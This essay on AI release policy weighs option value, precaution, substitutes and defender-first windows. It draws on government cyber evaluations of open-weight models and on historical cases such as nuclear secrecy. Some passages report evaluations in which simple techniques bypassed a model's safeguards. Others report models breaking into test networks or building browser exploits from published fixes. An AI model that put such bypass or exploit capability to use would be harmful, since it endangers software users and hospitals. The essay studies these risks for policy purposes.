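| Wait a year, learn nothing, then publish | 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 800 | −8 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then never publish | 0 | 0 |
| Release now in a form the laboratory can recall, limiting the harm to 80 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 80 | 82 |

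If the only choices are to publish now or never, publishing is better, with a value of 10 against 0. But if a test within the year will reveal the truth, waiting is worth 72. The option value is 62, the difference between waiting and publishing now.

If the laboratory learns nothing during the year, waiting is worth at most 0 and publishing now is better, even though the decision is just as irreversible as before. Irreversibility favours waiting only if waiting lets the laboratory learn something that could change the decision.

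The answer changes again if the laboratory can recall the model. If withdrawing it after the first signs of trouble would limit the harm to 80, releasing it now is worth 82, which beats waiting even for a perfect test. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that a company can recall a hosted model. But recall has to work quickly, because immediate release beats waiting in this example only if the harm stays below 180. Hosting may also bring less benefit than open weights. If it brought a benefit of only 85 instead of 100, it would be worth 68.5, slightly less than waiting. In that case, the laboratory could host the model during the year while running the test.

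*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives a rule that explains these results. An irreversible investment should be made only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Here, the expected loss from delay is 0.9 × 20, or 18. Without recall, a perfect test prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 800, or 80, so the laboratory should wait. With recall, the test prevents an expected loss of only 8, so the laboratory should release. Even without recall, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the loss from the year's delay exceeds about 89, since 0.9 × 89 is just over 80.

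### Imperfect tests and doubtful probabilities

No real test is perfect, but in this example even a poor one is worth waiting for. If the test passed every safe model and caught only a quarter of the unsafe ones, waiting would be worth 12, slightly more than publishing now. The laboratory would have to act on the result, however, because it gains nothing from testing first if it intends to publish either way.

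Waiting can also help even if the laboratory learns nothing from it. If defenders used the year to repair their software and halved the harm from an unsafe release to 400, waiting and then publishing would be worth 32. This is the argument for a defender-first window, and it would hold even if the laboratory already knew exactly how dangerous the model was.

The value of publishing now depends heavily on the 90 per cent figure. If the model had an 88 per cent chance of being safe, publishing now would be worth −8 instead of 10, while the value of waiting for a perfect test would fall only from 72 to about 70. A laboratory that can't estimate the risk to within a few percentage points therefore has a good reason to seek more information, if it can get any.

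A developer that has no useful test and does not trust any of the probabilities may have to compare outcomes without them. Under maximin, it would withhold even the recallable model, because the worst result of release is −80 and the worst result of withholding is 0. *Minimax regret* means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available result. Withholding a safe model would forgo a gain of 100, while releasing an unsafe one would cause a loss of 80, so this rule favours release. Its supporters like it because it counts lost benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcome. For published weights, both rules favour withholding, since an unsafe release would cause a loss of 800.

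The 1974 results covered all-or-nothing decisions and cases in which benefits rise linearly. But a laboratory can also choose how widely to release a model, and some later economists argued that the reason to wait often disappears when decisions are a matter of degree. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reply in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the reason to wait applies widely and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

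Option value can also be small compared with ordinary errors in estimating what is at stake. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but estimating the forests' basic value correctly mattered considerably more. A laboratory may likewise gain more from better estimating how much harm an attack would do than from refining its theory of when to wait.

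### Learning by releasing

Some things may be impossible to learn while a model stays private, because testers cannot think of everything that millions of users will try. OpenAI says in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it does not assume theory can predict every problem, and that people must test systems in the real world as well as in the laboratory. Its policy of *iterative deployment* is to release systems in succession and use what it learns from each to make the next one safer. A reader's comment on Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes the company's further argument that steady improvement is good for safety because society can adapt to each new model.

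If OpenAI is right, a laboratory that keeps its model private for a year may learn nothing by waiting, which is one of the cases in the table. Sunstein describes two attitudes to uncertainty, "wait and learn" and "act, then learn". Acting first keeps options open in climate policy, where it usually means cutting emissions before scientists know how bad the damage will be, but it may close off options when it means releasing a dangerous model.

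Using a model can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks, during limited use by staff, failed in new ways that the company's earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. It found that improving the model's results on the new tests also made the model behave more safely in use.

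OpenAI took this as support for iterative deployment, but the episode supports limited deployment much better than open release. The company learned from a small group of internal users and could stop the model when it misbehaved. If OpenAI had published the weights, it might have learned the same lesson, but it could not have paused every copy while making repairs.

Iterative deployment is also much better at revealing common failures than rare disasters. Suppose each release of a powerful model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. A hundred releases would carry nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one. If none occurred, the laboratory would still have learned very little about whether the risk was one in a thousand or zero, because a clean record would be about 90 per cent likely in the first case and certain in the second.

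A defender of iterative deployment can reply that disasters usually have warning signs. If clumsy attempts at bioterrorism come before successful ones, people can learn from them and improve the safeguards. The main uncertainty is whether danger grows gradually and whether somebody notices. Özcan and colleagues warn that people may not realise a model has crossed a dangerous threshold until after it has been released and misused. If the first serious failure could kill millions, the laboratory should look for ways to learn from smaller ones, for instance by testing a model on harmless microbes or giving a few supervised biologists access.

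### What withholding makes permanent

Withholding has irreversible effects too. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time is irreversible. If a company delays an oil project for five years, people permanently lose the use of the oil during those years. When patients die during a delay like those in drug approval, the loss is far worse, and a later release cannot reverse it.

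A decision preserves option value if people can change it later, even if some of its effects are permanent. A laboratory that withholds a model in January can release it in February. The deaths that an earlier release would have prevented are permanent, but the laboratory can still choose differently once it knows more. It loses that choice if it publishes the weights, because it cannot recall the copies. Withholding therefore has an advantage that a comparison of deaths on each side leaves out, but only while the laboratory remains able and willing to release.

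The ability to reverse a decision to withhold may not last. A company may gain a lead that no one else can close, come to depend on the profits, and lobby to keep the restrictions that protect them. A government that controls access during an emergency may keep that control afterwards. Estimates of the option value of withholding should account for this entrenched power, because it closes off later choices for everyone else.

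The main version of Commey's model of release policy assigns a one-time irreversible loss to open weights and none to controlled access. Commey notes that controlled access can also bring one-time losses, through a security breach at the provider, political capture, or the failure of a service that many people depend on, and varies these losses in further calculations. They can reverse the ranking of the policies, so assuming that only publication is irreversible prejudges part of the question.

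In the example with a perfect test, waiting was worth 62 more than publishing now. Publishing now would be better only if waiting caused an expected permanent loss of more than 62. If entrenched power were as bad as an unsafe release, a loss of 800, the year's delay would have to raise its probability by almost 8 percentage points. An increase that large seems unlikely from one company's one-year delay, but a permanent licensing system that only a few companies could satisfy might cause it.

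Irreversibility also comes in degrees. The OECD observes that a cleared forest may grow back looking much the same, though with different ecological features. Published weights stay public, but the danger from a model that finds software flaws falls as people fix those flaws. The danger from a method for making a new virus may last much longer, because nobody can repair human bodies in the same way. A laboratory should therefore be more reluctant to publish the virus method, even if both would do equal harm in the first year.

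### Very small chances of very large harms

A low probability is not enough to dismiss a danger. Sunstein thinks a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, although the expected number of deaths is only one. He also observes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980, even though the gamble costs slightly less on average. This is why they buy insurance. A laboratory that held back a model for the same reason would be accepting a small, certain loss to avoid a possible disaster.

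*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) defends special precautions against catastrophe, though Sunstein is a critic of strong precaution. One reason is that people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss is. Another is that politicians put off precautions when the costs come immediately and the benefits much later. A third is the difference between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they do not.

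When the possible harm is huge, a calculation can depend on probabilities nobody knows. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight. The first might justify a long delay and the second might not, but no laboratory can tell them apart by testing a model. If the calculation also includes everyone who might live in the future, as Bostrom's did in 2003, an even smaller chance could outweigh every patient alive today.

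Anyone can also imagine a tiny chance that withholding a model leads to catastrophe, because the model might have helped somebody stop an asteroid or a worse AI. One proposed form of precaution, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Martin Peterson, rules out any option with a non-zero probability of a sufficiently terrible outcome. A laboratory that applied this literally would have to rule out every option, including withholding.

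It is best to ask for a plausible mechanism before multiplying a threat's probability by its harm. The bioethicist David Resnik argues that people should take reasonable measures against threats that are both serious and plausible. He considers a threat plausible if there are good scientific arguments for it, such as a precedent or a close analogy, even if its probability seems extremely low. A model that has guided amateurs through several hard steps in growing a virus presents a plausible threat. A vague fear that any intelligent program might somehow end the world does not meet this standard until somebody describes how it could happen and finds evidence for some of the steps.

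This standard will miss dangers that nobody understands yet, and new technology can produce such dangers. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argues that when regulators know little about an irreversible harm, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. A laboratory can keep that option with only a short delay, by hosting a powerful new model for a few months before publishing its weights, even if it has no particular disaster in mind. A speculative danger may justify that much delay without justifying a permanent refusal to publish.

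### Evidence that would settle a case

People who disagree about precaution in general may still agree about a particular model once they have the relevant facts. The most useful fact is what the laboratory expects to learn by waiting. The laboratory should name the test, say when the result will arrive, and state in advance which results would lead it to release the model. Critics could then check whether the test can detect the danger. If no result would persuade the laboratory to release the model, it can't justify withholding the model by saying it is waiting for information, and needs another reason.

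The laboratory also needs to know how much damage people could do before a recall, and whether hosted access would give honest users most of the benefit. It can estimate that damage by having testers misuse the hosted model while a separate team tries to detect them and shut the model down. To estimate the benefits lost by waiting, it could ask hospitals and researchers how they would use the model during the delay and what substitutes they have.

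For a model that finds software flaws, these facts will often support a hosted release, with the weights published later if defenders repair enough software. For a model that gives amateurs working help with a dangerous virus, the decision would depend on how much it helps them beyond existing sources and whether vaccine researchers can use it safely without the weights. If it helps amateurs a great deal and hosted access serves the researchers well, both Gardiner's and Steel's versions of precaution favour keeping the weights private. If the researchers need the weights, Gardiner's rule no longer determines the choice, and the laboratory has to compare the lives the researchers could save with the chance of an epidemic, even if its estimates are rough.

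## Does withholding change what happens?

A laboratory that keeps its own weights private cannot stop a rival from publishing an equally dangerous model. If a rival is about to do so, withholding may hurt honest users without protecting anyone. The old excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will" is therefore sometimes a good reason to release a model.

### The replaceability argument

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) tested the excuse that someone else will do the work anyway. George is a chemist with small children, poor health and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the post will go to a man who has no scruples and will pursue the work with more zeal. If only results count, George should accept, since his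 family will gain and the weapons will be developed more slowly.

Williams thought this reasoning left out George's special responsibility for what he does himself, rather than what others do. George has built part of his life around opposing such weapons, and he would lose his integrity if he had to drop that commitment whenever someone else's plans meant that dropping it would have better results. But Williams thought the consequences could sometimes outweigh integrity. In his companion example, Jim can save 19 captives only by shooting a twentieth, and Williams thought Jim probably should. A company has no life to build around a commitment, so an engineer has a better claim than her employer to refuse regardless of the results.

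Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, distinguished the claim that someone else will do the harm anyway from the claim that one person's share of it is too small to matter. Against the second claim, he imagined 100 bandits who meet 100 villagers, each with a bowl of 100 beans. If every bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit noticeably harms any villager, but all the villagers go hungry. Similarly, releases that each add a little marginal risk can together cause serious harm, and a developer that stays just below the best open model still adds to the total risk.

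The claim that someone else will do it anyway is harder to dismiss. For someone who judges acts by their results, the claim holds when a substitute would serve the same harmful purpose, reach the same people at about the same time, and appear whatever the laboratory did. Often at least one condition fails. For example, a rival may be persuaded not to release a substitute, as happened with the student in Munich who dropped a plan to publish a copy of GPT-2.

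If everyone will soon have an equally good substitute, withholding a capability does little to stop attackers, but honest users also lose little. The laboratory's decision then hardly matters, which is not a reason to release. A case for release based on substitutes has to show that attackers will find them and defenders will not.

A short delay can prevent harm even if a substitute is certain to arrive. Suppose extortionists would use a released model to attack 20 hospitals a month, and a rival will publish an equally good model in five months. Withholding prevents 100 attacks, or fewer if the extortionists have other tools or later make up for lost time. If engineers also use the five months to repair enough software to cut later attacks to 15 a month, then even after the rival's model is published, the delay still prevents five attacks a month.

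### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey built a mathematical model around the possibility that attackers find substitutes and defenders do not. It has three groups:

- *Well-equipped attackers*, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries.
- *Ordinary defenders*, such as hospital engineers and volunteers who maintain free software, often have neither option.
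- *Casual attackers* use whatever is free and easy.

Each group finds an adequate substitute at its own yearly rate, λ. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of having a substitute after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for well-equipped attackers and 0.70 for defenders. At these rates, after a year of withholding, the attackers have a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute and the defenders a 50 per cent chance. Immediate release would have given both groups the capability, so withholding reduces the chance of having the capability or a substitute more for defenders (by 50 percentage points) than for attackers (by 39).

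Release raises a group's chance of access by e^(−λ*t*), so the slower group gains more. Commey gives a case where attackers are slower, with a rate of 0.2 compared with 1.5 for defenders. This might fit a field where the defenders are rich companies that can build their own tools. After a year, release adds 82 percentage points to the attackers' chance of access and 22 to the defenders', so it helps the attackers about 3.7 times as much.

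The effect of release depends on how useful the capability is to each side, as well as how quickly each would acquire it anyway. With acquisition rates of 2 for attackers and 0.5 for defenders, release adds 14 percentage points of access for attackers and 61 for defenders. But if the capability is five times as useful to an attacker as to a defender, attackers gain slightly more from release, at 0.68 units against 0.61.

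Casual attackers neither steal weights nor pay for smuggled access, so they gain almost the whole capability if it is released and almost none if it is withheld. A laboratory that cannot delay a foreign intelligence service for long may therefore still have a good reason to withhold, if enough people would commit crimes with a free tool but would not go looking for one. Commey concludes that if a state already has an equivalent model, withholding is justified only when the casual misuse and lasting losses it avoids outweigh what defenders lose.

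### How long a head start has to be

A defender-first window protects people only if the selected defenders finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which a selected defender gets protection working, λ the rate at which well-equipped attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. Commey shows that the chance of success is

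μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The fraction on the left is the chance that the defender would beat the attacker if time were unlimited. The expression in brackets is the chance that one of them finishes before the window closes.

Suppose defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers three months (λ = 4). For a one-year window, the fraction is 0.111 and the bracket 0.989, so the window succeeds 11 per cent of the time. Commey's standard rates are kinder. Defenders take about five months (μ = 2.5) and attackers just over a year (λ = 0.95), which gives 0.725 × 0.968, or about 70 per cent. The same formula gives the results for other windows:

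| Length of window | μ = 0.5, λ = 4 | μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3% | 18% |
| 3 months | 8% | 42% |
| 6 months | 10% | 60% |
| 1 year | 11% | 70% |
| No end date | 11% | 72% |

Withholding a model for longer soon stops helping. In the slow case, extending the window from one year to two changes almost nothing, while doubling the defenders' speed raises the chance of success from 11 to 20 per cent. A laboratory in that position would do more good by paying for engineers to install repairs than by keeping the model private for another year. Commey therefore suggests ending the window when milestones are met, such as tested patches, instead of on a set date.

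### Which policy comes out best

Commey then compared four policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time. The comparison covered 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including the rates above, the amount of casual misuse, and the loss from being unable to recall published weights.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best | What tends to favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | Moderate casual misuse, and many defenders who use the model well |
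| Defender-first window, then open weights with safeguards | 31.3% | More casual misuse, but broad access still valuable |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | Severe casual misuse, and attackers slow to find substitutes |
| Open weights with few restrictions | 6.8% | Very little casual misuse |

Safeguards on open weights do well here even though Commey assumes that skilled attackers remove them, because they still put off some casual attackers.

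Publishing weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of the input combinations in the table. That is not the probability that a laboratory should do it, because Commey chose a range for each input and spread the combinations across it without evidence that every part of the range was equally likely. Wider ranges raised the share for controlled access from 18.3 to 32.3 per cent, and narrower ones cut it to 7.7 per cent, with no new evidence in either case. Some wins were also close to ties, including 118 of the 642 for the defender-first window.

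A more serious limitation is that Commey's model assumes each group finds substitutes independently. Commey acknowledges that this excludes shared shocks. The publication of a strong open model is such a shock, because attackers and defenders can download it on the same day. After that, they differ mostly in whether they have the hardware and skill to use it. If most substitutes arrive this way, withholding gives well-equipped attackers a smaller advantage over defenders than the separate rates suggest.

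### How far behind are open models?

Government testers have measured how quickly open models catch up in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared models on 70 short tasks that ranged from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

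CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. Later results put the gap in about the same range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. In December, AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held" when Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, about five months after Anthropic introduced it.

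The danger can change even when the gap between open models and the leading ones stays the same, because open models keep reaching levels that recently seemed alarming and the leading models keep improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-protected network with no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. A laboratory that withholds such a model today is protecting people from a different capability than the one Anthropic withheld in April.

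Open models have also lagged in reliability. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models completed it six and seven times. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the gap less to knowledge of hacking than to the ability to keep a long operation going after setbacks. Attackers can partly make up for unreliability by trying again, since AISI estimated that one long run costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus. The simulated network had no active defenders, though, and retrying would work less well on a real network, where a failed attempt may set off an alarm.

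These lags can replace the invented attacker rate in Commey's formula, if attackers get their substitute on the day an open model catches up. A defender with μ = 2.5 would then have a 57 per cent chance of finishing within four months and a 77 per cent chance within seven. For a defender with μ = 0.5, the chances would be 15 and 25 per cent. The lag only approximates the attackers' real waiting time, because a spy who steals the weights does not have to wait for an open model, and a criminal without the hardware may wait much longer.

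The maker of a substitute can also delay releasing it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August and gave selected security partners early access. Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even at Commey's more favourable rates, a two-week window succeeds only about 9 per cent of the time.

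### What counts as an adequate substitute?

Some critics thought substitutes for Mythos Preview already existed on the day Anthropic announced it. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), the security company Aisle reported that its researchers had extracted the code relevant to flaws Anthropic had showcased and given it to smaller, cheaper models, including some with open weights. These models recovered much of the same analysis.

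Critics replied that Aisle had done the hardest part by choosing the code. If a program has 10,000 functions and one contains a dangerous flaw, a small model that always spots the flaw but also raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of sound functions will produce about 200 false alarms along with the real one, and somebody has to check them all. Recognising a flaw is also much easier than writing a reliable exploit for it. Aisle answered that a good surrounding system, which selects code and checks the results, matters more than the model. In June the company claimed that its system was outperforming Mythos in several tests (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026).

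The experiment is good evidence that small models could explain flaws once someone had pointed them to the right place. It does not show that an attacker in April could have found and exploited the same flaws without Mythos. If Aisle is right about the surrounding system, skilled companies and state agencies had a partial substitute for Mythos early on, but casual attackers did not.

A weaker model can also be more useful to a criminal. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals have more to gain from agents they can run privately, where no host can see what the agents do. Tests that rank models by skill don't measure this advantage.

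By the end of summer, there was a much closer substitute. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", less than six months after its announcement. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in showing that its own restrictions are worthwhile, but researchers at Epoch AI also found the model dangerous. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but not yet delivered to users. It built web pages that could steal visitors' files, and it defeated all six Firefox versions released between 17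 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. Their preparations had cost more than $100,000, and similar attacks on Chrome failed.

The Firefox result also changes what μ should measure. A defender has finished only when users have installed her repair, because an attacker can use the published repair to find the flaw.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

If open models are good substitutes, attacks should rise after they appear, and several agencies reported a rise. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency called the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind,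 and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. In spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate had risen more than sevenfold. Investigators suspect that AI was used in many of these cases. On 5 December, Newsweek reported an FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

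The British report is the most useful on substitutes because it names two routes that attackers took. Resold access is a concern for supporters of vetting and hosting, because it let some attackers reach restricted services without stealing any weights. But none of the three reports gives the share of attacks that depended on an open model, or estimates how many attacks the same people would have carried out with older tools. The Japanese figures count reported breaches, and companies may report more breaches when hacking is in the news.

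GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August and the rise began in September. People who favour withholding can take this timing as evidence that attackers had been waiting for such a tool, and that Anthropic's restriction had therefore delayed them. Those who favour release can reply that the attacks came anyway and that more defenders should have had Mythos in April. To choose between these interpretations, investigators would need to know which models the attackers used in spring and what stopped them from doing more.

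In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) tried to work out what would have happened without the restriction. Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had become public in April. Lambert thought hacking would have accelerated, without a sudden jump in risk, based partly on how little seemed to change in the month after GLM-5.3's release. After a wave of critical flaws in October, Lambert largely stood by the argument, though less comfortably, and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

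The effects of releasing GLM-5.3 in August are a poor guide to what would have happened if Mythos had been released in April. By August, Anthropic's partners had been searching their software for months, and Fasano and colleagues credit them with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The partners may not have repaired enough of them in time, but at least some of the work was done before GLM-5.3 was released. A temporary restriction is also meant to prevent an acceleration.

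### What secrecy did for nuclear physics

Physicists faced the same uncertainty about rivals in 1939, and historians now know a good deal about what the rivals did. Late in 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus. If each split released spare neutrons, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and a chain reaction might produce power or a bomb. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, suggesting that physicists keep any evidence of such neutrons to themselves.

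Joliot-Curie's team found the neutrons and published in March. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had similar results, which they asked an American journal to hold back. Szilard's allies appealed to Joliot-Curie by telegram, but he replied that he had considered the question and thought it best to publish. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a Secret* (1976), the French team believed in open science, wanted credit for the discovery, and doubted that the secret would hold. Their next paper, in April, estimated that each split released about 3.5 neutrons. Within days, scientists in Germany wrote to the government about the possibility of a nuclear explosive. The Americans gave up and published too.

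The replaceability argument is fairly strong here, since several groups could do the experiment and at least two laboratories had the answer within weeks of each other. Szilard's silence could have gained time only if everyone else had also kept quiet, so one refusal was enough to defeat the effort. Although others would soon have found the neutrons, Joliot-Curie could not truthfully claim that his paper made no difference, because the German letters followed it so closely.

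Secrecy worked better in 1940. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and Fermi's group at Columbia University found that very pure graphite was suitable. Szilard wanted to withhold the measurement. Fermi disliked secrecy and objected, but George Pegram, the university's dean of graduate studies, sided with Szilard, and the group did not publish. The German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite's absorption and concluded that it was too high, probably because his sample was impure. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came from a plant in occupied Norway that the Allies sabotaged and bombed. Germany never built a working reactor.

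The withheld paper would have shown the Germans that better graphite was worth having. How much its absence delayed them is uncertain. At least one German physicist suspected impurities, and army officials seem to have thought that purifying enough graphite would cost too much. Germany also put far less money into the work than the United States did.

The two attempts at secrecy differed in how easily a rival could replace what the physicists withheld. Any good laboratory could make the neutron counts that Szilard first tried to keep secret, but getting the right answer about graphite took unusually pure material, and the few people who had that answer agreed not to publish it. Withholding an AI model's weights is more like withholding the graphite result when the capability depends on a difficult, expensive step that rivals may get wrong. It is more like Szilard's first attempt when several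 companies are a few months away from the same capability and one of them intends to publish.

### What nobody has measured

For AI, the arguments over substitutes turn on quantities that Commey lists as still unmeasured:

1. *How long well-equipped attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route.* The lag of open models covers only one route. Investigators could record which model an attacker used in each breach and how the attacker obtained it.
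2. *How long ordinary defenders take, and what it costs them.* This has to include whether they may legally use the substitute. A small hospital cannot buy smuggled access, and may lack the hardware for a large open model.
3. *How long defenders take to turn access into working protection.* Laboratories could ask partners to log when they got the model, when they tested each repair, and when most users had installed it.
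4. *How many people would attack only if the tool were free and easy to get, and how much harm they would do.* The people who now use resold accounts may be a different group.
5. *How much extra protection comes from giving the model to more defenders, and how the cost of protecting compares with the cost of attacking.* A thousand volunteers may check a thousand neglected programs, or all check the same popular one.
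6. *How often a provider's controls block legitimate defence.* Hugging Face met such refusals while it was investigating its July break-in, but nobody knows how common they are or how quickly a provider can override one.

In Commey's calculations, controlled access was the best policy in 2.5 per cent of combinations of inputs when the number of casual attackers was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 per cent when it was in the highest. No other input that Commey reports changed that share as much. The number of casual attackers is also among the hardest inputs to estimate before release, because these people have not yet looked for a tool.

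## When release or secrecy defeats its own purpose

An act is *self-defeating* when it increases the harm it was meant to reduce. For example, a laboratory might publish or withhold a model that finds security flaws in order to protect hospitals, and either choice may lead to more break-ins than it prevents.

A policy defeats its own purpose when it worsens the problem it was meant to reduce. Most drawbacks of a policy are side effects instead. Hair loss is a side effect of chemotherapy, but a treatment that caused more cancer than it cured would defeat its purpose. Withholding a model to protect hospitals from attack may also slow a vaccine project, and people who value security and medicine differently can disagree about whether that is worthwhile. They can still agree to reject the policy if it leads to more attacks on hospitals and its only purpose was to reduce them. Some backfiring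 is normal, and a release that enables 20 attacks still serves its aim if it prevents 30.

### What double effect can excuse

In that example, the 20 hospitals may be ones that nobody would otherwise have attacked, so their patients would be harmed by a release that protects other people. The doctrine of double effect can excuse this, because the laboratory neither wants the 20 attacks nor relies on them. It cannot excuse a release that prevents 20 attacks and enables 30, because the harm then outweighs the good, whatever the laboratory intended. It also cannot excuse a laboratory that never tried to estimate how many attacks its release would prevent or enable.

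The doctrine also forbids using harm as a means. A researcher might publish a working exploit, hoping that a few break-ins will shame the software's maker into repairing it. Her plan depends on the break-ins, so the doctrine forbids it even if it leads to fewer attacks in total. This objection does not apply if she publishes a warning and expects the maker to act before anybody attacks, because that plan can succeed without any break-ins. Someone who judges acts purely by results would see no difference between the two plans if they led to the same number of attacks.

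### How release can backfire

Security teams use a commercial program called Cobalt Strike to imitate an intruder and test their own networks. Its maker, Fortra, screens buyers, but criminals have used pirated copies for years. In June 2024 a police operation coordinated by Europol reported 690 internet addresses linked to criminal copies, and service providers had shut down 593 of them by the end of the week. The case is good evidence that a defensive tool can help attackers, but it doesn't show that the program did more harm than good, because nobody has counted the break-ins that legitimate tests prevented.

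Research on preventing a disaster can also supply the means for one. In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines, and linked the spores to a flask he kept for vaccine tests. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, a vetted scientist killed people with spores from a defence programme.

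People can use a detector to learn how to evade it. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study the threat and learn to detect it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) report in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that when the team ran Grover's articles through its own detector, the ones that got past it were harder to detect from then on, unless the detector could train on many of them. A propagandist with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way before posting them.

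Safety research can speed up the technology it is supposed to make safe. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's judgements of which of two results is better. Christiano saw it as a step towards AI that does what people want. OpenAI then applied the method to GPT-3, and reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter model. The method helped make ChatGPT useful enough to attract a mass audience, which drew money and competitors into the field. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano argued that the method had sped up AI only modestly, because companies had other ways to make models useful, and that harder safety work depended on it. His argument is plausible, but it relies on a guess about how fast AI would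 have developed without the method.

### How secrecy can backfire

People cannot repair a flaw they do not know about. The US National Security Agency, which is supposed to protect American networks as well as spy on foreign ones, reportedly kept a flaw in Windows secret for more than five years. Microsoft released a repair in March 2017, and a month later a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. In May, criminals used the tool to spread the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England. The hospitals had two months to install the repair, so secrecy was only part of the cause. But if the agency had told Microsoft years earlier, far fewer computers would have been vulnerable when the tool leaked.

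A restricted release can also leave some defenders without access. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* accepts that giving Mythos Preview first to the makers of widely used software made sense. But it warns that Anthropic's staff and the large partners lack specialist knowledge of medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. An attacker with that knowledge could use such a model to find flaws that no defender has looked for. The essay therefore recommends giving access to specialists in those fields, which would reduce the danger without a public release.

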